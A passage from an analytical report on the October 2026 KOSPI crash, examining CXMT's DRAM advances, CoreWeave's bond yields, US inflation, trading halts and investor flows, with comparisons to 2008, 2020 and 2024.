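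That comparison depends on F, which CXMT did not publish. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, compared the new design on an older process with the conventional design on a more advanced one:

4F² at 15 nanometers: 4 × 15² = 900 square nanometers

6F² at 12.2 nanometers: 6 × 12.2² ≈ 893 square nanometers

The cells are almost the same size, so CXMT may need the new design just to match the density that its rivals achieve with the old one. US export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features, and a better cell layout partly makes up for not having them.

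CXMT also gave no figures for performance, production volume or the share of chips that work. Those figures matter because a smaller cell doesn't make memory cheaper if the process takes more steps or ruins more chips. *中 '4F²' 발표에 놀란 시장…삼성·하이닉스 추월은 '아직'* (권, 2026) reports that the industry expected meaningful volumes at the end of 2027 at the earliest, and more realistically in the first half of 2028.

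Both Korean makers were working on the same idea. Samsung had shown a working 4F² prototype in February 2026 and said the design could produce more than 20% more chips per wafer. SK hynix had presented its own version in 2025.

In the processes already in use, CXMT was well behind:

| DRAM process generation | Samsung's mass production | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| 1z | September 2019 | main process in October 2026 |
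| 1a | October 2021 | mass production from September 2026 |

Samsung has since introduced two more generations. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities put the gap at five to seven years, measured by the start of mass production. Kwon wrote that other industry estimates were three to four years.

The gap was also wide in HBM. CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E even though only 20–30% of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Even in late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*), while Samsung was already supplying the next generation, HBM4, to Nvidia.

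CXMT was ahead in at least one product, LPDDR6, a new standard of low-power memory for phones. It announced mass production on 29 August and said no other company had yet brought such a chip to market. *S.Korean investors reportedly eye Samsung, SK Hynix as CXMT takes global lead* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the first chips went into a folding phone from Xiaomi.

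### The threat from CXMT's growing output

CXMT's production capacity was probably a bigger threat to Korean profits than its new cell. S&P Global Market Intelligence forecast that the company's DRAM revenue would rise 507% in 2026 and its average selling price 206%. Revenue is price times volume, so these figures imply that CXMT would sell about twice as much memory as in 2025:

6.07 ÷ 3.06 ≈ 1.98

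Profits from the shortage were funding CXMT's further expansion. S&P forecast a gross margin of 85.7% for the year and capital expenditure of 80.5 billion yuan, up 62%. That expenditure was about a third of what SK hynix planned to spend. In September, Wang (2026) had pointed out in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that higher profits gave the company more money to expand into HBM and LPDDR6.

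CXMT took 9% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Samsung Electronics had 38%, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to figures from the research company Counterpoint reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

A company with 9% of the market can still affect the price. If CXMT's share of output is similar to its share of revenue, increasing its production by half would add about 4.5% to the world's supply. If demand stayed the same and responded as weakly to price as in the earlier shortage example, the price would have to fall by more than 20% for buyers to take the extra chips. But AI demand was growing, so the extra supply might only have eased the shortage.

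CXMT's weakness in HBM gave the Korean makers only limited protection, because CXMT made ordinary DRAM, which had become more profitable than HBM in 2026. On the morning of 13 October, Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities described the fear that more Chinese supply would reduce the three big makers' margins and market shares in 2027 and 2028. Han added that CXMT had announced a launch, not successful mass production (성, 2026, *中 CXMT '기술 추격' 우려⋯삼성전자 4%·SK하이닉스 5%↓*).

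Investors already expected the boom to end, so share prices depended heavily on profits in 2027 and 2028. If Chinese supply ended the boom a year earlier than they expected, the shares would be worth much less.

### The session of 13 October

American investors reacted first. On Monday 12 October, Micron fell 3.9% and SanDisk 6.0%. On Tuesday the KOSPI opened 3.1% lower and set off a sidecar in the morning, the first triggered by falling prices in about two months. It fell as low as 5,911.11, down 7.41%, before closing at 6,035.35, according to The Korea Daily's *KOSPI — Plunges 5.46% to Barely Defend the 6,000 Mark* (2026).

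The sell-off was mainly in chip stocks. Samsung Electronics fell 7.39% and SK hynix 10.09%. The two companies make up about 46% of the KOSPI and account for roughly 4 percentage points of its 5.46% fall, so the other companies in the index lost between 2% and 3% on average. The Kosdaq fell only 1.43%.

Yonhap's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026) reported that foreign investors sold a net 4.51 trillion won of shares. Individuals bought a net 2.23 trillion and institutions 1.69 trillion. Foreign investors sold less two days later, on the day of the crash.

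Fear of a memory glut explains the day's fall better than the news about CXMT, which many reports blamed. A glut would hurt every memory maker, including CXMT, which would have helped cause it. If investors had believed that CXMT was about to take business from Samsung and SK hynix, they should have wanted its shares, but these fell 5.22% on Monday, 2.79% on Tuesday and 2.11% on Wednesday.

Share price falls elsewhere in Asia also point to a cause broader than Chinese competition in memory chips. Kioxia dropped 11% in Tokyo, which *키옥시아 11% 급락...中 CXMT 신제품 개발에 경쟁 우려 확산* (오, 2026) attributed to CXMT, although Kioxia makes NAND and CXMT makes DRAM. SoftBank lost 8% in the same morning's trading (Chan, 2026, *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 7% on semiconductor share sell-off*). It is a Japanese investment group that owns part of OpenAI, and cheaper Chinese memory chips pose little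 threat to it.

Yonhap quoted Han again after the close, and this time Han cited OpenAI's revenue and the completion of the Korean chipmakers' buybacks. CXMT's announcement probably triggered the selling of memory shares, but investors were already nervous about AI spending.

### CoreWeave's bonds

In June 2026 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, sold bonds that pay 9.625% a year and mature in 2032. The bonds are unsecured, so if the company fails, bondholders have no claim on particular assets such as its processors. By 14 October they were trading at less than 80 cents on the dollar, according to 鲍 in *CoreWeave股价暴跌15%债券入困境，马斯克惊呼“吓人”，CEO称订单储备强劲*.

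A lower price means a higher yield, the yearly return a new buyer earns by holding the bond until it matures. Someone who pays 80 for a bond with a face value of 100 receives 9.625 a year in interest, or 12% of the purchase price. The buyer also receives 100 when the bond matures in less than six years, and that gain of 20 raises the return to about 15% a year.

This was far above what other risky companies had to pay. The average yield on American bonds below investment grade was 8.41% that day, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's problem was therefore mostly specific to the company.

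CoreWeave's interest-bearing debt rose from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $35.6 billion in June 2026, according to Huxiu's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026). Net interest cost it $640 million in the second quarter, about a quarter of its revenue. It planned capital expenditure of $35–39 billion for the year but expected revenue of no more than $13.2 billion, so it needed investors to keep providing new money to carry out the plan.

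The bonds CoreWeave has already sold still pay 9.625%, whatever price they trade at. The 15% matters for new borrowing. Suppose a company borrows the full cost of a $10 billion data center:

interest at 9%: $10 billion × 0.09 = $900 million a year

interest at 15%: $10 billion × 0.15 = $1.5 billion a year

The higher rate adds $600 million a year in interest. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, estimated that CoreWeave could earn at most about 5% on its investments. On this data center that would be $500 million, less than the additional interest alone. If the company could afford only the original $900 million of interest, it could borrow $6 billion instead of $10 billion and would order about 40% less equipment, including memory.

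A 15% rate is close to the worst case for CoreWeave, because it also borrows against its processors, and lenders usually charge less for secured loans. But Luria argued that CoreWeave's business lost money even at the old rate, because it borrowed at 9% to earn 5%, so each new data center destroyed value.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in a memo that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. The company had $104.2 billion of orders and said these were enough to cover all its debts. But CoreWeave has to build the data centers before customers pay to use them. Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights pointed out that CoreWeave's building leases last longer than its customers' contracts, and asked why customers would renew if there were too much computing power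 when those contracts ended.

Brannin McBee, one of CoreWeave's founders, said the company would immediately have strongly positive cash flow if it stopped building. That may reassure lenders, but a halt would hurt memory makers, because they sell to CoreWeave's suppliers only while it keeps building.

Investors also sold shares in other AI companies on 14 October. The falls at the close come from Lee for the first four companies and from 권 for the two memory makers.

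| Company | Business | Fall on 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AI cloud | 15.46% |
| Dell | AI servers | 11.27% |
| Nebius | AI cloud | 10.08% |
| Oracle | software and cloud | 8.83% |
| SanDisk | NAND | 5.33% |
| Micron | DRAM and NAND | 4.10% |

Oracle has a profitable software business, but it had been expanding its data centers aggressively and had multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI. That made it vulnerable to doubts about OpenAI's revenue and to higher interest rates. Dell fell partly because Barclays downgraded it that day and said it had not yet seen a meaningful change in Dell's business from AI (龙, *CoreWeave暴跌15%，AI算力生意遭遇融资考验*).

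Chip industry executives were also worried about funding. On 12 October Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said financing costs and return on investment were major challenges for AI, although he expected demand to stay strong for two to three years. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said capital could become a tighter constraint than chips or electricity, according to 권.

Trouble at CoreWeave would not stop most AI spending, because the largest cloud companies have profits to spend. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, expected high interest rates to hurt companies below the top four much more. But memory prices are so sensitive to small surpluses that spending cuts by the weaker borrowers alone could lower them.

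### Inflation, interest rates and oil

On the same day, the US government reported that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, more than economists had expected. Traders increased their bets that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise interest rates again in October. The yield on the 10-year US Treasury bond briefly rose above 5.3%, and the 30-year yield reached 5.63%.

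Treasury yields are the starting point for other borrowing costs, since lenders charge companies more than they charge the government. They also affect share prices, because investors want a higher return from shares when safe bonds pay more. If investors want 10.25% a year instead of 10%, the memory maker in the earlier valuation example, with two boom years left, is worth about 264 instead of 269, only 2% less. Higher Treasury yields alone could not have caused falls of around 10% in Korean chip shares.

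Inflation didn't start the trouble at CoreWeave either, since its bonds had already fallen sharply the day before the report. By Monday 12 October, the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default for five years had risen to about 8.8% of the amount insured, from 5.5% at the end of June. Phillips and Peck add that the jump in long-term Treasury yields on the morning of 14 October had reversed by the end of the day, apparently because worried investors moved money from AI companies into government bonds. Han and others were right that rates worried investors, but fear about AI seems to have moved Treasury yields that day at least as much as yields moved AI shares.

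Interest rates may have mattered more for the flow of foreign money. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities suspected that global funds were moving from emerging-market shares into bonds because bond yields were so high. But Lee acknowledged in 윤's report that foreign investors kept selling Korean shares even after Treasury yields came back down.

High oil prices added to the inflation problem. On 13 October Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $105.20 a barrel, compared with about $72 in late February, before the Iran war. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked Saudi Arabia, and traders feared for exports from the Persian Gulf. South Korea imports nearly all its oil, so high prices hurt its economy more than the US economy. But Brent fell 1.4% on 13 October, so oil cannot explain the timing of the sell-off.

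### What was new, and what was Korean

CoreWeave's borrowing costs were the most important new information. Investors had worried for months about whether AI companies would earn enough to justify their spending, but now lenders were asking a large buyer of AI processors for a return of 15%. That could reduce orders within months, whereas CXMT's new cell was unlikely to affect supply before late 2027. The report on OpenAI was also new, but the news was less bad than its headline number suggested. By October, investors already knew about high oil prices, China's progress in memory and slower growth in DRAM prices.

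Only Samsung's result and the end of the buybacks were specific to Korea. CXMT threatened memory makers everywhere, but no other large stock market depended on them as heavily as South Korea's. Inflation, CoreWeave and OpenAI affected AI shares around the world.

Shares fell further in Seoul on the same global news. The main American index of chip shares fell for six sessions in a row to 14 October and was down 7.5% for the month, Phillips and Peck reported. The KOSPI, which includes banks, carmakers and drug companies as well as chipmakers, had lost about 13% since its slide began on 6 October.

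The US inflation report and CoreWeave's 15.46% fall both came after the KOSPI closed on 14 October, so Korean investors could not react to them until the Seoul market opened on Thursday morning.

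## The fall of 15 October and the worst week since 2008

The KOSPI opened at 5,673.01 on Thursday 15 October, 335.80 points (5.59%) below Wednesday's close, as investors in Seoul reacted to the overnight news from the United States. It finished 454.59 points below Wednesday's close, so almost three-quarters of the day's loss had occurred by the open.

Korean brokers had expected a bad start, but 김 (2026) reports in *고점 대비 40% 녹아내린 코스피…증시 전망도 '시계제로'* that they also expected bargain hunters and TSMC's results to help the index recover part of the loss during the day. Instead, the index fell further.

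### Thursday by the clock

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | KOSPI opens down 5.59%, Kosdaq down 4.79% |
| 9:07 | Main-board sidecar |
| 9:12 | Kosdaq sidecar |
| 12:23 | Exchange halts the Kosdaq |
| 12:38 | Exchange halts the main board for 20 minutes |
| About 1:08 | Continuous trading resumes on the main board after a ten-minute auction |
| 3:30 | KOSPI closes at 5,554.22, down 7.57%; Kosdaq at 760.82, down 7.65% |

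The fall slowed after the steep opening. The KOSPI took more than three and a half hours to lose another 2.6% and reach the level at which the exchange halts all trading. The sidecar probably did little to slow the fall, because it lasted only five minutes. Lee reported that it was the main board's 27th sell-side sidecar of the year.

The Kosdaq opened with a smaller loss than the KOSPI but reached its own 8% threshold 15 minutes earlier. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are listed on the KOSPI, but many of their suppliers are on the Kosdaq. Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering, which make equipment for chip factories, each lost about 15%, more than either chipmaker.

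Foreign investors bought a net 216 billion won of Kosdaq shares that day, while Korean institutions and individuals sold, according to 윤. Foreign selling, the main pressure on the KOSPI, therefore can't explain why the Kosdaq fell just as far.

The exchange had last halted both boards on the same day on 29 July, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026). The KOSPI stood at about 5,528 when trading stopped on 15 October, and it almost certainly reached its low for the day after trading resumed. 김 reports that the index was more than 9% down at that low, which means below 5,468. By the close it had risen at least 1.6% from the low.

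The "8%" in many headlines is therefore the fall during trading. The KOSPI closed down 7.57%, a smaller daily loss than those of 8 June (8.29%), 23 June, 2 July and 28 July. But the 15 October close was the lowest since early April, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI’s Week-to-Date Loss Reaches 15.5%* (2026).

The fall of 23 June was twice as large in points. The index lost a record 910.71 points that day, and the 9.99% drop was the fifth-largest in its history (박, 2026, *9.99% 내린 코스피, 역대 최대 낙폭…900선 무너진 코스닥(2보)*).

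The two falls also differed in timing. On 23 June the KOSPI opened only 0.34% lower and then lost 9.7% by the close, as 메트로신문's *'검은 화요일' 코스피, 10% 급락하며 '역대 최대 낙폭' 기록* (2026) shows. On 15 October most of the fall came at the opening, before Koreans could trade, and the index lost a further 2.1% by the close. This fits the view that American news set off the October fall.

### How much came from the two chipmakers

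Samsung Electronics fell 9.48% and SK hynix 11.06%. If the two together made up about 46% of the KOSPI that morning, SK hynix had about 20%, judging by its share price and the KOSPI's total market value, and Samsung about 26%. Their contribution to the index's fall was then:

(0.26 × 9.48) + (0.20 × 11.06) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

The other companies account for the rest. Dividing that by their combined weight of 54% gives their average fall:

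(7.57 − 4.7) ÷ 0.54 ≈ 5.3%

| | Weight | Change in price | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 26% | −9.48% | −2.5 points |
| SK hynix | 20% | −11.06% | −2.2 points |
| All other companies | 54% | about −5.3% | −2.9 points |

The result does not depend much on the exact weight. If the two chipmakers made up 50% of the index, with Samsung at 30%, they accounted for 5.1 of the 7.57 percentage points, and the other companies fell 5.0% on average.

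If chip shares alone had fallen, the KOSPI would have lost less than it did on 13 October, and the exchange would not have halted trading. The index reached the 8% fall that triggers a halt because other shares fell too.

The index was also less concentrated than in June. If the weight had been at its peak of 59%, the same changes in share prices would have lowered the index by about 8.2% at the close.

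Companies other than Samsung and SK hynix contributed more to the KOSPI's fall on Thursday 15 October than to its fall on Tuesday 13 October. The two chipmakers fell almost as steeply on Tuesday, by 7.39% and 10.09%, but the index lost only 5.46%. With the same weights, the chipmakers account for about 0.7 percentage points of the difference between the two days' falls, and the other companies for about 1.4.

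| Company | Business | Change on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | electronic components | −15.36% |
| Daeduck Electronics | circuit boards | −10.69% |
| SK Square | largest shareholder of SK hynix | −10.21% |
| LG Innotek | camera modules and chip substrates | −9.17% |
| Samsung Life Insurance | insurance; owns Samsung Electronics shares | −7.51% |
| Hyundai Motor | cars | −5.74% |
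| LG Energy Solution | batteries | −4.62% |
| KB Financial | banking | −1.57% |
| Celltrion | drugs | +1.28% |
| Yuhan | drugs | +5.09% |
| Samsung Biologics | contract drug manufacturing | +5.50% |

Samsung and SK hynix directly contributed about two-thirds of the fall. Many of the steepest falls were in companies that supply the electronics industry or own shares in those two chipmakers, so the chip industry's total contribution was larger. For the same reason, the losses of companies other than the two chipmakers don't cleanly measure how the market outside AI performed.

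But the selling had also spread to companies with little connection to memory. Hyundai Motor, for example, had lost only 1.56% on Tuesday. One possible reason is that higher American interest rates make car loans more expensive. Another is that investors who need cash often sell whatever they can, including shares they have no doubts about. Banks and drug makers held up better, so investors were still choosing between companies.

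At the close the main board was worth 4,581 trillion won, according to 김. A fall of 7.57% to that level implies a loss of about 375 trillion won in one day:

4,581 ÷ (1 − 0.0757) − 4,581 ≈ 375

The market had lost 20% of its value since 6 October, when it was worth 5,723 trillion won, and 38.5% since the record close in June, when it was worth 7,450 trillion won.

### Friday's rebound and the loss for the week

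On Friday 16 October the KOSPI rose for the first time in eight sessions. It gained as much as 4.6% during the day, to 5,809.94, but closed only 2.05% higher at 5,668.05, recovering a quarter of Thursday's loss.

The Kosdaq was stronger, rising more than 6% at one point and triggering a sidecar, a temporary halt on program buy orders, according to 서울신문's *코스피 2%대 상승, 8거래일만 반등...코스닥은 매수 사이드카* (2026).

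The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks rebound over 2% on eased chip rout, Fed bets* (2026) credits part of the recovery to Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve. Warsh spoke optimistically about the American economy and AI at a meeting in Bangkok, and did not signal whether interest rates would rise that month. Seo Sang-yong of Mirae Asset Securities thought it meaningful that Warsh remained positive about AI's growth despite worries over the companies' credit.

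The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks open higher after 7-day losing streak* (2026) reported that American producer prices had risen in September by the most in four and a half years. Major American AI and chip shares had also fallen again overnight. Doubts about AI spending remained, and Friday's buyers were mostly responding to lower prices and to Warsh's tone.

The Korean market was closed on Friday 9 October, so the week's loss runs from the close on Thursday 8 October:

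5,668.05 ÷ 6,625.93 − 1 = −14.46%

The table also splits each day's change into the move from the previous close to the opening price, which mostly reflects overnight news, and the move while the market was open.

| October | Close | At the opening | Opening to close | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 | 6,625.93 | | | |
| Monday 12 | 6,384.24 | −0.07% | −3.6% | −3.65% |
| Tuesday 13 | 6,035.35 | −3.1% | −2.4% | −5.46% |
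| Wednesday 14 | 6,008.81 | +0.44% | −0.9% | −0.44% |
| Thursday 15 | 5,554.22 | −5.59% | −2.1% | −7.57% |
| Friday 16 | 5,668.05 | +1.80% | +0.2% | +2.05% |
| Week | | −6.5% | −8.5% | −14.46% |

Over the whole week, the KOSPI lost more during Korean trading hours than overnight, although most of Thursday's crash happened overnight. This was because of Monday, when shares opened almost unchanged and then fell by more than 3%.

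In The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares plunge over 3 pct on tech sell-off* (2026), Lim Seung-mi, an analyst at Hana Securities, gave two domestic reasons for Monday's fall: chip-focused ETFs were rebalancing, and investors feared that Samsung and SK hynix had finished their buybacks. The split is only a rough guide to causes, because investors may take hours to act on overnight news, and some foreign news arrives while Seoul is trading. Still, overnight news from the United States can't easily explain the whole week.

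The index rose as much as 2.57% on Wednesday but lost the gain and closed slightly lower, according to Jun (2026), in *KOSPI falls for 6th session, barely holds above 6,000*. Investors sold as the index rose on both Wednesday and Friday.

The KOSPI fell 16.2% in the four sessions between the closes on 8 and 15 October. The chipmakers fell further, Samsung by about 20%, from 262,000 won, and SK hynix by about 25%, from roughly 1.68 million won. These figures imply an average loss of 10–11% for all the other companies.

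Press figures for these periods don't always match the closing prices. EconoTimes reported a 15.5% loss for the week up to Thursday, but the loss calculated from closing prices is 16.2%.

Thursday's close was 40.8% below the June high of 9,385.59. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities put the fall at 40.4%, which corresponds to an index level of about 5,594, so Lee may have calculated it before trading ended.

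The KOSPI closed at 7,003.74 on 2 October (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI rebounds to close above 7,000 for 1st time in 5 sessions*) and lost 20.7% over the next seven sessions.

### Compared with 2008, 2020 and 2024

金融界 reported that this was the KOSPI's worst week since October 2008, which is consistent with the index's losses in the crashes of 2020 and 2024. The KOSPI lost about 13% in the worst calendar week of March 2020. The August 2024 crash fell on a Friday and the following Monday and was followed by a partial recovery, so the index did not lose as much as 5% in either calendar week.

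The strongest challenge to October's record as the worst week since 2008 is a week in July 2026, when the KOSPI lost 17.2% between Tuesday and Thursday. For that record to hold, gains on the Monday and Friday of the July week must have reduced its loss to less than October's 14.46%.

Counting trading sessions rather than calendar days keeps weekends from affecting the comparison. The figures below for earlier falls come from 김's article, which measures how long the index took to regain its previous level.

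| Period | Sessions | Fall | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–19 March 2020 | 7 | 25.7% | 39 sessions |
| 2–5 August 2024 | 2 | 12.1% | about 10 months |
| 27 February – 4 March 2026 | 3 | 19.2% | 34 sessions |
| 4–8 June 2026 | 3 | 14.9% | 7 sessions |
| 28–30 July 2026 | 3 | 17.2% | 10 sessions |
| 6–15 October 2026 | 7 | 20.7% | |

The October 2026 slide most closely matches that of March 2020, because both lasted seven sessions. The 2020 fall was 5 percentage points larger and came as governments were closing shops, factories and borders, when almost every company stood to lose revenue. In October 2026 investors' doubts centered on one industry, whose largest Korean company had just announced a record profit.

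The crash of October 2008 was part of a banking crisis. The KOSPI lost about 20% in the week ending 24 October, around half of it on the Friday. Korean banks had relied heavily on short-term dollar loans, which they struggled to renew after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed. The won fell steeply along with shares.

Nothing similar happened to the won in 2026. It stood at 1,338.3 to the dollar on 14 October, slightly stronger than 1,342.8 on 8 October, although the KOSPI had lost 9% in between.

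The 2008 and 2026 crashes also called for different remedies because their causes differed. On 30 October 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the Bank of Korea up to $30 billion, which dealt directly with the shortage of dollars, and the KOSPI rose almost 12% that day. A similar loan in 2026 could not have settled whether AI companies will earn back what they spend.

The market fall of August 2024 was mainly caused by borrowed money. Investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates to buy assets in other currencies, a practice known as the carry trade. When the yen rose, the loans became more expensive to repay. For example, a yen debt worth $100 becomes $110 if the yen gains 10%, even if the value of the assets hasn't changed. Many investors responded by selling the assets they had bought.

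South Korea's market fell furthest in October 2026, but Japan was at the center of the August 2024 crash. On 5 August 2024 the Nikkei lost more than 12%, compared with about 9% for the KOSPI.

김 calculates that the KOSPI took an average of just over 14 sessions to recover from its double-digit falls earlier in 2026. That figure is too optimistic because it counts only the four falls from which the index recovered and omits the 10.4% drop of 6–8 July, which the market had still not made up in October. One of the four recoveries took 34 sessions, so the average is also a poor guide to what to expect after any particular fall.

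Lee Kyoung-min's comparison covers much longer periods. In seven earlier crises, including those of 1987, 1997, 2000 and 2008, the median fall from peak to trough was 43.7%. A fall of that size from the June high would take the index to about 5,284, close to the 5,300 below which Lee expected only limited further losses. A crash can go deeper than the median, though, and three of the other six falls must have been at least as large. At its low on 29 July, the KOSPI was already 43.9% below its high.

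The VKOSPI, a measure of investor fear, offered no clearer signal. It reached 56 on 15 October, which implies typical daily moves of about 3.5%. David Chung of the investment firm Redpoint Partners told Lee that after the VKOSPI passed 45 in the crises of 2008, 2011 and 2020, the KOSPI rebounded within three months 84% of the time.

Chung doubted that the pattern still applied, because 45 had become a normal reading in 2026 and the June peak had been far above 56. A high reading used to show that investors were unusually frightened, but by October it could just as well mean that Korean shares had been volatile for months.

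### Why Taiwan, Japan and the United States fell less

The changes for the other Asian markets come from EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026).

| Index | Change on 15 October |
|---|---|
| KOSPI | −7.57% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | −4.9% |
| TAIEX (Taiwan) | −3.41% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | −1.03% |
| Nasdaq Composite (United States) | +0.08% |
| S&P 500 (United States) | +0.33% |

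The American figures are for the session that began after Seoul closed. All three main American indexes had fallen the day before, when the inflation report came out. But the Nasdaq, despite its many technology companies, lost only 0.44% on 12 October and 0.15% on 13 October, while the KOSPI lost a total of 8.9% over the two days.

One reason is that the Nasdaq includes the companies that pay for data centers as well as those that supply them. If Microsoft or Amazon spends less on servers, it keeps cash that would have gone to chipmakers. Investors who thought the company was spending too much may welcome that. For Samsung and SK hynix, the same decision means fewer orders and probably lower prices. The KOSPI has many suppliers to the AI industry but no company that buys AI processors on the scale of Microsoft or Amazon.

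American chip shares are a better comparison, and they fell sharply. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the main American index of chip shares, was down 7.5% for the month by 14 October. On Friday 16 October SOXX, an ETF that holds American-listed chip shares, lost more than 4%. It was the ninth straight daily loss, the fund's longest losing run since 2006, EconoTimes reported. The Korean market had already closed for the week, so Friday's drop could not have affected the KOSPI's rebound that day.

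Japan's Nikkei fell more partly because it weights companies by share price, with some adjustments, which gives SoftBank and makers of chip equipment a lot of influence. These companies all depend on AI spending, but none of them sells memory.

Taiwan is the most revealing case because its market depends on chips at least as much as South Korea's. Its index set a record close of 49,822.55 on 6 October (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close at record high but fall short of 50,000 points*, 2026), when the KOSPI was about 24% below its record. By 14 October Taiwan's index had slipped only 2.4%, to 48,625.83 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close up 0.59%*, 2026). After Thursday's drop it was down 5.7% from 6 October, while the value of the Korean main board had fallen 20%.

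Concentration cannot explain that gap, because TSMC alone made up 41.5% of the TAIEX in early June. If TSMC had fallen by about 10%, the average for the Korean chipmakers, that alone would have taken more than 4% off the index. The TAIEX lost only 3.41%, so TSMC must have fallen much less than Samsung and SK hynix, unless most other Taiwanese shares rose on a day of heavy selling across Asia.

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so it would also lose orders if AI companies cut their spending. But its prices are less at risk, because a customer designs a processor for TSMC's manufacturing process and would need many months and a lot of money to move it to another factory. Memory buyers can switch between makers far more easily.

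Profit margins do not explain the difference. TSMC has an operating margin of about 60%, so by the earlier rule for companies with fixed costs, a 10% price cut would remove about 17% of its profit. The same cut would remove about 13% of profit at SK hynix, which has a margin of 76%. But TSMC's prices change slowly, while contract prices for ordinary DRAM almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026 alone and can also fall quickly.

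CXMT's progress also threatened the Korean companies but not TSMC, which does not make DRAM for sale. Korea's market was also about to lose SK hynix's large buyback, while Taiwan's faced no similar loss.

If Taiwan's 5.7% fall roughly reflects the effect of general worries about AI, inflation and interest rates on a chip-dependent market, then most of the KOSPI's 20% fall came from fears about memory chips and from conditions in the Korean market. The comparison is inexact because investors had good news to look forward to from TSMC. Some took profits on its shares the day before its investor conference on 15 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares rise as TSMC retreat limits gains* (2026), but others may have held on for the results.

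Buyers were also quicker to return to TSMC. Taiwan's index fell again on Monday 19 October, but late purchases of TSMC and other large technology companies limited the loss, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end lower but fall limited as tech stocks rally late* (2026).

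## Why few buyers stepped in during October

The KOSPI fell faster in late July than in October, but it climbed back above 7,000 in August. In mid-October some analysts expected a slower recovery, because the investors who had bought in the summer had less money or less reason to buy again. Lee made this argument on 18 October. Foreigners had sold a net 200 trillion won of Korean shares in 2026, and David Chung of Redpoint Partners said that what mattered was "who is willing and able to absorb it."

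Every sale has a buyer, so a shortage of buyers must mean that investors would buy only at much lower prices.

### Who sold and who bought

| Net purchases, trillion won | Foreign investors | Institutions | of which pension funds | Retail investors | KOSPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | −0.76 | +3.61 | | −2.93 | −5.98% |
| 12 October | −2.02 | | +0.15 | | −3.65% |
| 13 October | −4.54 | +1.69 | +0.05 | +2.23 | −5.46% |
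| 15 October | −3.62 | +1.69 | | +1.29 | −7.57% |

Foreign investors had been selling since 2 October, when the index was still rising. Park (2026) reports in *Seoul stocks fall as foreign profit-taking, Samsung earnings caution weigh* that they sold a net 2.61 trillion won on 7 October and institutions sold 0.67 trillion, leaving retail investors as the main buyers. According to Jun, foreign investors sold a net 17.69 trillion won on the main board between 1 and 16 October. That is about 1.8 trillion per session.

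Foreign selling was much heavier in October than in the summer. Foreigners sold 163.6 trillion won in the first half of the year. Subtracting first-half and October sales from Chung's total of 200 trillion leaves only about 19 trillion for the whole third quarter. Heavier foreign selling therefore accounts for part of the difference between July and October, regardless of any change in buying.

June is a better test because foreigners sold even more then, about 2.3 trillion won per session. The KOSPI slipped from about 8,800 at the start of June to about 8,300 at the start of July, a fall of less than 6%. It fell 17% between the end of September and October 16, with less foreign selling per day. That suggests buyers were less willing to step in during October than in June.

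Prices can fall without much selling if bad news persuades everyone that shares are worth less. Most of the loss on 15 October came at the opening, and the index fell less during trading hours that day than on 12 October, even though foreigners sold far more on the 15th. Opening prices partly reflect foreign sell orders, so this comparison only roughly separates the effect of news from the effect of selling. Still, the figures don't suggest that buyers demanded larger price cuts to absorb the same amount of selling as the week went on.

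The trading in October followed a common pattern. Edaily found that over the previous four years, foreigners led the selling on days when the KOSPI fell, while retail investors bought most of the shares. On 29 July, by contrast, households sold heavily and institutions bought twice as much as they did on 15 October.

### Households and leveraged funds

Losses from the summer left households with less money to buy shares in October. 윤 reported that individuals lost 6.31 trillion won on single-stock leveraged and inverse products between 27 May and 14 August, according to figures regulators collected from ten large brokers. Such losses use up savings and reduce the collateral available for new margin loans. Households still bought on both of the worst days in October.

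The change is clearest in the single-stock funds. Individuals bought a net 15.3 trillion won of them between 27 May and 30 July, then sold a net 2.3 trillion by 28 September, according to 문 (2026), in *레버리지 ETF 규제 약발 끝났나···국감 질타 속 다시 커진 '반등 베팅'*. They started buying again when prices fell in October, but their net purchases of the 14 leveraged funds from 1 to 27 October came to only 305 billion won, about a fiftieth of the May–July total.

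Between 8 and 16 October, individuals also bought a net 934 billion won of KODEX Leverage, a fund that aims to return twice the daily change of the KOSPI 200. Some of this probably appears in the table as institutional buying, because brokers who supply ETF units to households often hedge by buying shares or futures. The institutions' 1.69 trillion won on 15 October may therefore include household money, and Korea may have had fewer independent buyers than the table suggests.

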